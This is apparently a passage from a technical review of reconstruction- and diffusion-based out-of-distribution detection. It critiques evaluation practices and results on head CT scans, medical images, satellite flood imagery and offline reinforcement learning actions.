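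The paper's MNIST results suggest how much the set-up can matter. Its own autoencoder averaged 0.947 without the new penalty and 0.984 with it, a gain of 0.037. The convolutional autoencoder in its table of earlier methods averaged 0.897. The 0.050 gap between the two plain autoencoders is larger than the gain from the penalty. Differences in architecture probably explain some of that gap, and using anomalies to choose checkpoints may explain some too.

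*Quantum-Assisted Generative Anomaly Detection* (2026) trains a model for 500 epochs, measures AUROC on a validation set every five epochs and keeps the best checkpoint. It also uses the validation set to choose the threshold that maximises the share of anomalies caught minus the share of normal inputs flagged. Both steps need labelled examples of normal and anomalous inputs. The procedure is sensible for a hospital or factory that has such examples, but the resulting accuracy doesn't apply to an engineer who has none.

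*A Domain Knowledge Informed Approach for Anomaly Detection* (2025), a study of sounds inside electric cars, describes two ways to choose a model when only healthy recordings are available. An engineer can choose the model with the lowest reconstruction error on new healthy recordings, or make artificial faults and choose the model that detects them best. The study treats selection with real labelled faults as an ideal to aim for, because real faults are unavailable when the model is chosen.

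Javid and colleagues raised DUO's average AUROC by 0.023 when they used real OOD images to choose its inner layer and noise levels. That gain is about two-fifths of DUO's lead over EigenScore. Selecting a model with OOD examples can therefore produce a substantial part of a typical improvement without a better method.

### When unfamiliar inputs are rare

*Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks* (2018) pools several OOD datasets and applies a single threshold to all of them, because a deployed detector can't change its threshold to suit each kind of unfamiliar input. In most applications, nearly all inputs are familiar, but half of the test images in the DUO benchmark are OOD, and in one-class CIFAR-10 the share is 90%.

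Suppose a system receives 10,000 inputs, of which 1% are OOD, and its detector has an FPR95 of 20%. The detector's threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs, so it flags the other 5% of the 9,900 ID inputs, which produces 495 false alarms. It also accepts 20 of the 100 OOD inputs and flags the other 80. Only 80 of the 575 flagged inputs, or about 14%, are OOD.

The same detector looks very different when OOD inputs are more or less common:

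| OOD share of 10,000 inputs | OOD inputs caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,000 | 250 | 94% |
| 10% | 800 | 450 | 64% |
| 1% | 80 | 495 | 14% |
| 0.1% | 8 | about 500 | 1.6% |

AUROC and FPR95 are the same in every row because neither depends on how common OOD inputs are. An engineer therefore can't use them alone to work out how many alarms will be worth investigating.

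At the same threshold, even a detector with an FPR95 of zero would raise 495 false alarms in the 1% case. It would catch all 100 OOD inputs, but only 17% of its alarms would be real. To reduce the false alarms, the engineer would have to loosen the threshold. Accepting 99% of ID inputs would cut them to 99, and if the detector still caught 60 of the 100 OOD inputs, 38% of its alarms would be real. FPR95 doesn't measure how many OOD inputs the detector would catch at that threshold.

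Whether 14% is acceptable depends on what happens after an alarm. If a person can check each flagged input in a few seconds, 575 checks may be worthwhile to reduce the OOD share of accepted inputs from 1% to about 0.2%. If every alarm stops a car or delays a diagnosis, 495 needless interruptions would probably lead people to switch the detector off. The figure of 495 holds only if familiar inputs keep the same range of scores as the held-out data. A new camera or a change in lighting could raise the reconstruction error of ordinary images and produce many more false alarms.

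## Tests on medical scans, satellite images and control data

A hospital's detector has to notice corrupted scans or unfamiliar diseases, which is a different task from picking out house numbers among photographs of animals. Researchers have tested reconstruction detectors on practical problems like the hospital's, but several of the studies lack a simple baseline, such as average brightness, that would show whether the task needs a generative model.

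### Three-dimensional head scans

*Unsupervised 3D out-of-distribution detection with latent diffusion models* (Graham, Pinaya and colleagues, 2023) extended DDPM-OOD, which averages over many noise levels, to three-dimensional scans. A diffusion model would need too much memory to work on millions of voxels (three-dimensional pixels), so a VQ-GAN, a kind of autoencoder, first compresses each scan into a smaller grid of codes. The method adds noise to the codes at 50 levels, and the diffusion model restores them from each. The score is based on the squared error and LPIPS between each decoded result and the original scan, both standardised on held-out ID scans.

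Graham and colleagues used computed tomography (CT) scans of heads as ID data, with 614 for training and 47 from a separate source for testing. Their OOD data were 220 scans of other kinds, such as liver CT and magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), and 705 corrupted copies of the test scans. They compared their method only with a transformer that computes the likelihood of the compressed codes. The table gives AUROC for grids of codes with 1/512 and 1/64 as many positions as the scan.

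| OOD scans | Transformer, 512 times | Diffusion, 512 times | Diffusion, 64 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liver CT | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Head MRI | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.720 |
| Hippocampus MRI | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.035 |
| Voxel values cut to 1% | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.003 |
| Top slices missing | 0.286 | 0.946 | 0.461 |
| Front–back flip | 0.656 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Left–right flip | 0.494 | 0.612 | 0.535 |
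| Very faint noise | 0.481 | 0.593 | 0.597 |

With the stronger compression, the diffusion detector was perfect on all ten kinds of far-OOD scan. With the weaker compression, its score was almost completely inverted on two kinds of nearly black scan, the same failure seen on easy inputs in the photo benchmarks. Voxel values lie between 0 and 1, so none exceeds 0.01 after the cut to 1%, and even a blank reconstruction has a mean squared error of at most 0.0001. Graham and colleagues suspect that the same amount of noise hides less of a larger grid, so the model could restore these scans from many noise levels. They trained the weaker-compression version to imitate work on higher-resolution scans, so the problem could return there.

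Average brightness alone would be enough to detect a scan whose values have dropped to 1%. In *Limitations of Out-of-Distribution Detection in 3D Medical Image Segmentation*, Vasiliuk, Frolova and colleagues (2023) use similarly simple statistics in a baseline that counts how many voxels have each intensity, compresses the counts with PCA and measures the Mahalanobis distance from the training scans. They tested it on chest CT and brain MRI with 13 kinds of shift, including new scanners, other patient groups and synthetic artefacts. Its mean FPR95 was 0.25, against 0.31 for the best of six established detectors. An earlier version, described in *Solving Sample-Level Out-of-Distribution Detection on 3D Medical Images* (2022), came second in one track of a public challenge on medical OOD detection.

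Vasiliuk and colleagues did not test reconstruction detectors because earlier comparisons had found them weaker than self-supervised ones, so their result gives no direct comparison with reconstruction. Some of Graham and colleagues' results show that reconstruction can detect changes that the histogram baseline cannot. Their diffusion model perfectly detected scans flipped from front to back, a change that leaves every intensity count the same.

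### Diffusion paths instead of reconstructions

*Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging via Diffusion Trajectories* (Abdi, Caetano and colleagues, 2025) scores an image by the path it takes towards noise, as DiffPath does, without reconstructing the image. The path here has only five steps.

The tests used six collections of small medical images. In the near-OOD tests, the OOD images came from classes in the same collection that were left out of training, often the diseased ones. In the far-OOD tests, they came from the other collections. The reconstruction detector in the comparison is a diffusion model conditioned on healthy images, and it scores inputs by squared error and LPIPS together. The path detector used one model for all the colour collections and another for all the greyscale ones.

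| ID images | Reconstruction, near | Path, near | Reconstruction, far | Path, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood cells | 0.842 | 0.896 | 0.860 | 0.956 |
| Skin | 0.748 | 0.773 | 0.660 | 0.991 |
| Bowel tissue | 0.834 | 0.921 | 0.914 | 0.966 |
| Kidney cells | 0.624 | 0.646 | 0.800 | 0.999 |
| Pneumonia X-rays | 0.826 | 0.868 | 0.728 | 1.000 |
| COVID-19 X-rays | 0.672 | 0.893 | 0.682 | 0.707 |
| Average | 0.758 | 0.833 | 0.774 | 0.937 |

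The path detector performed best in every comparison and took 55 milliseconds per image, compared with 940 for the reconstruction detector, which ran its network 100 times. However, Abdi and colleagues re-implemented the reconstruction detector and did not test DDPM-OOD.

For skin images and pneumonia X-rays, reconstruction error was worse at detecting an entirely different kind of image (far-OOD) than an unseen class of the same kind. This would make sense if some far-OOD images are easier to reconstruct, as a plain X-ray may be compared with a detailed photograph of skin. Abdi and colleagues average their results over the far-OOD collections, so the results cannot confirm this explanation. They also include no colour or brightness baseline, although some far-OOD pairs compare colour images with greyscale ones.

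The path detector's performance depends heavily on its training data. Its AUROC on unseen classes of blood cell was 0.896 with a model trained on bowel tissue but 0.597 with one trained on ImageNet. The detector also gives a single number per image, so it would not show a doctor which part of the image was unusual, whereas a reconstruction detector can do so by mapping the error.

### Why small lesions are hard to detect

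Averaging reconstruction error over a whole image dilutes the signal from a small anomaly. Suppose a lesion raises the squared error by 0.1 on each pixel it covers in an image of 128 × 128 pixels. A lesion of 6 × 6 pixels covers 0.2% of the image and raises the mean error by 0.00022. If healthy images have a mean error of 0.005 with a standard deviation of 0.001, the lesion shifts the score by about 0.2 standard deviations, which gives an AUROC of about 0.56 if the scores are Gaussian. A lesion of 30 × 30 pixels shifts the score by 5.5 standard deviations, which makes detection almost perfect.

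Scoring each pixel separately keeps local errors from being diluted, but anomalies are still difficult to detect because healthy anatomy also produces errors. *Leveraging healthy population variability in deep learning unsupervised anomaly detection* (2023), a study of brain scans that measure sugar uptake, found that regions that vary more between healthy people are harder to reconstruct. Dividing each voxel's error by the standard deviation of that voxel among healthy people raised the correlation with simulated anomalies, but only from 0.441 to 0.487.

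The share of lesions that a detector finds also depends on how researchers count them. In *MIRTO*, Kafee Hernashki and Chatterjee (2026) used MRI scans of 312 people with brain tumours to test four detectors trained on the same healthy data. Across thousands of reasonable evaluation procedures, the choice of detector explained only 14% of the variance in the share of lesions found, and the definitions of a lesion and of a hit mattered more.

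A good score for a whole slice of the brain doesn't prove that the detector responded to the tumour. When a mismatch in axis order put one diffusion model's error maps in the wrong orientation, its AUROC for individual voxels fell from 0.873 to 0.583, but its AUROC for slices barely changed. Kafee Hernashki and Chatterjee point out that any map tracking how much brain a slice contains can score well at slice level. They also cite a study by Meissen and colleagues in which marking the brightest voxels in one type of MRI outlined lesions better than several trained detectors did.

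*Deep Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Brain Imaging* (2025), a large benchmark, reports the best results on large, bright lesions and found that most methods did not improve with more training data. The review *Unsupervised Deep Generative Models for Anomaly Detection in Neuroimaging* (2025) reports that better reconstruction can reduce sensitivity because the model starts to reproduce the lesions too.

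### Satellite images before and after a flood

Le Bellier and Audebert (2024), in *Detecting Out-Of-Distribution Earth Observation Images with Diffusion Models*, began with the easy task of detecting satellite images with more than 10% cloud, using a diffusion model trained on 8,000 cloud-free images. The model's squared error gave an AUROC of 0.851, lower than the 0.883 from average pixel brightness, which needs no training. But the diffusion model had the better FPR95, at 0.291 against 0.416.

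ODEED, which was designed for detecting floods, adds no random noise. It moves an image along the diffusion model's deterministic path to a chosen noise level, then follows the path back and compares the result with the original. A perfect calculation would return every image exactly, whether familiar or not. The error therefore comes from the network's mistakes and from the limited number of steps, much as the error of Osada and colleagues' invertible network comes from rounding. The detector works only if this error is larger on unfamiliar images.

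Le Bellier and Audebert trained one model on pre-flood images of Germany and another on pre-flood images of Louisiana. They tried to detect any image taken after the flood, images with visibly flooded roads or buildings, and images of the other region. The table gives AUROC with Germany as the ID region first, then Louisiana. The nearest-neighbour detector uses features from a network trained with labels for roads and buildings.

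| Detector | After the flood | Visible flooding | Other region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, squared error | 0.284 / 0.263 | 0.579 / 0.685 | 0.849 / 0.283 |
| One denoising step, squared error | 0.288 / 0.422 | 0.685 / 0.734 | 0.863 / 0.335 |
| One denoising step, LPIPS | 0.745 / 0.909 | 0.605 / 0.768 | 0.796 / 0.821 |
| ODEED, squared error | 0.656 / 0.690 | 0.836 / 0.869 | 0.412 / 0.609 |
| ODEED, LPIPS | 0.879 / 0.945 | 0.753 / 0.641 | 0.543 / 0.683 |
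| Nearest neighbours | 0.519 / 0.764 | 0.701 / 0.543 | 0.936 / 0.809 |

Inverted scores are common here. In both regions, the autoencoder reconstructed images from after the flood better than images from before it, possibly because muddy water or haze hid fine detail, though Le Bellier and Audebert did not test this. When tested on the region it was not trained on, the autoencoder detected images of Louisiana but failed to detect images of the other region. We would expect this if images of Louisiana are harder to reconstruct whichever region the model has learned. The results for CIFAR-10 and house numbers are similar, with detection working in only one direction.

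ODEED has the highest AUROC on both flood tasks, with LPIPS as the best distance when the whole image looks different and squared error when the flood covers only part of it. The best noise level also varies with the task and the distance. Le Bellier and Audebert tuned it on a validation set, which presumably included flooded images.

The results on visible flooding may also be based on very few images. Almost all the reported FPR95 values for that task are multiples of 1/15 for Germany and 1/35 for Louisiana, which suggests that the test sets contained only about 15 and 35 flooded images. In that case, the AUROC of 0.836 for Germany would have a standard error of about 0.06.

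Le Bellier and Audebert applied each model to the other region's floods and found that detection accuracy stayed similar. The AUROC of ODEED with LPIPS was nearly the same on images from after the flood in Louisiana (0.945 and 0.946), but it fell from 0.753 to 0.458 for visible flooding in Germany. The scores of familiar images also shifted, so an engineer who moves a detector to a new region has to set the threshold again.

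### Actions outside a recorded dataset

Offline reinforcement learning trains a controller, called a policy, from a fixed record of past actions and rewards, without letting it try anything new. Training estimates each action's value, the total future reward it should bring. The estimate can be far too high for actions missing from the record, and the policy then learns to prefer those actions.

DOSER, the method that Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) introduce in *Beyond Penalization*, uses denoising error to find such actions. One diffusion model learns which actions the record contains for each state of the robot, and another learns which states it contains. Scoring an action a in state s takes two steps:

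1. Draw a noise level σ and add noise to the action, which gives a + σ·ε.
2. Denoise the result once and measure its distance from the original action.

As a formula, with D as the denoiser:

E(s, a) = ‖a − D(a + σ·ε, σ, s)‖

The detector flags the action as OOD if E exceeds a chosen percentile of the errors on the recorded actions. Wang and colleagues use the 99th percentile for varied records and lower percentiles, down to the 60th, for some narrow records. At the 80th percentile, the detector flags a fifth of the recorded actions.

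DOSER does not reject every OOD action. Another network predicts the state that the action would lead to. If that state is itself OOD, or worth less than the state that the best familiar action leads to, training pushes the action's value towards the lowest possible one. Otherwise the action gets the target

0.9 × (value of the best familiar action + gain in the value of the next state)

If the best familiar action is worth 100 and the gain is 5, the target is 94.5. The new action looks better than the familiar one only if the gain exceeds about 11, so the reward for exploring is conservative.

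To test detection, Wang and colleagues added noise to 5,000 recorded actions. AUROC was 0.964 at a noise scale of 0.5, 0.998 at 1 and 1.000 at 5. At the 99th-percentile threshold, the detector caught 58% of the actions with the least noise and wrongly flagged 0.9% of the originals. The largest noise is easy to detect because the policy can only choose values between −1 and 1, so a simple range check would catch most of those actions. Wang and colleagues compared the detector with a conditional VAE and two measures of model uncertainty, but not with anything as simple as the distance to the nearest recorded action.

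DOSER improves the policy less than its detection scores might suggest. Over nine simulated walking and running tasks, it averaged 93.2 on a scale where 100 is roughly expert performance, against 93.0 for the best earlier method. A version of DOSER that penalised every detected OOD action averaged 91.6. SVR, an older method that applies a uniform penalty using a conditional VAE, averaged 91.4, so the better detector alone may have contributed little. DOSER also depends on its predictions of the next state. When Wang and colleagues substituted a poorly trained prediction network on one task, DOSER could score lower than the version with the uniform penalty.

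Wang and colleagues report no test on OOD actions that are easy to denoise. The earlier example with ID values of +1 and −1 shows why one is needed. Suppose a robot can pass an obstacle on the right (+1) or the left (−1), while 0 leads straight into it. An ideal denoiser always returns a value between −1 and +1, so the error on the action 0 is always below 1. The error on a recorded action exceeds 1 whenever the noise carries it past zero. DOSER's noise levels have a median of 0.5, and with one draw per action this happens to more than 1% of recorded actions. The 99th-percentile threshold is therefore above 1, and the detector would never flag the action 0. Wang and colleagues did add random noise to recorded actions, but this seldom produces an action midway between two good ones, so it doesn't specifically test for this failure.
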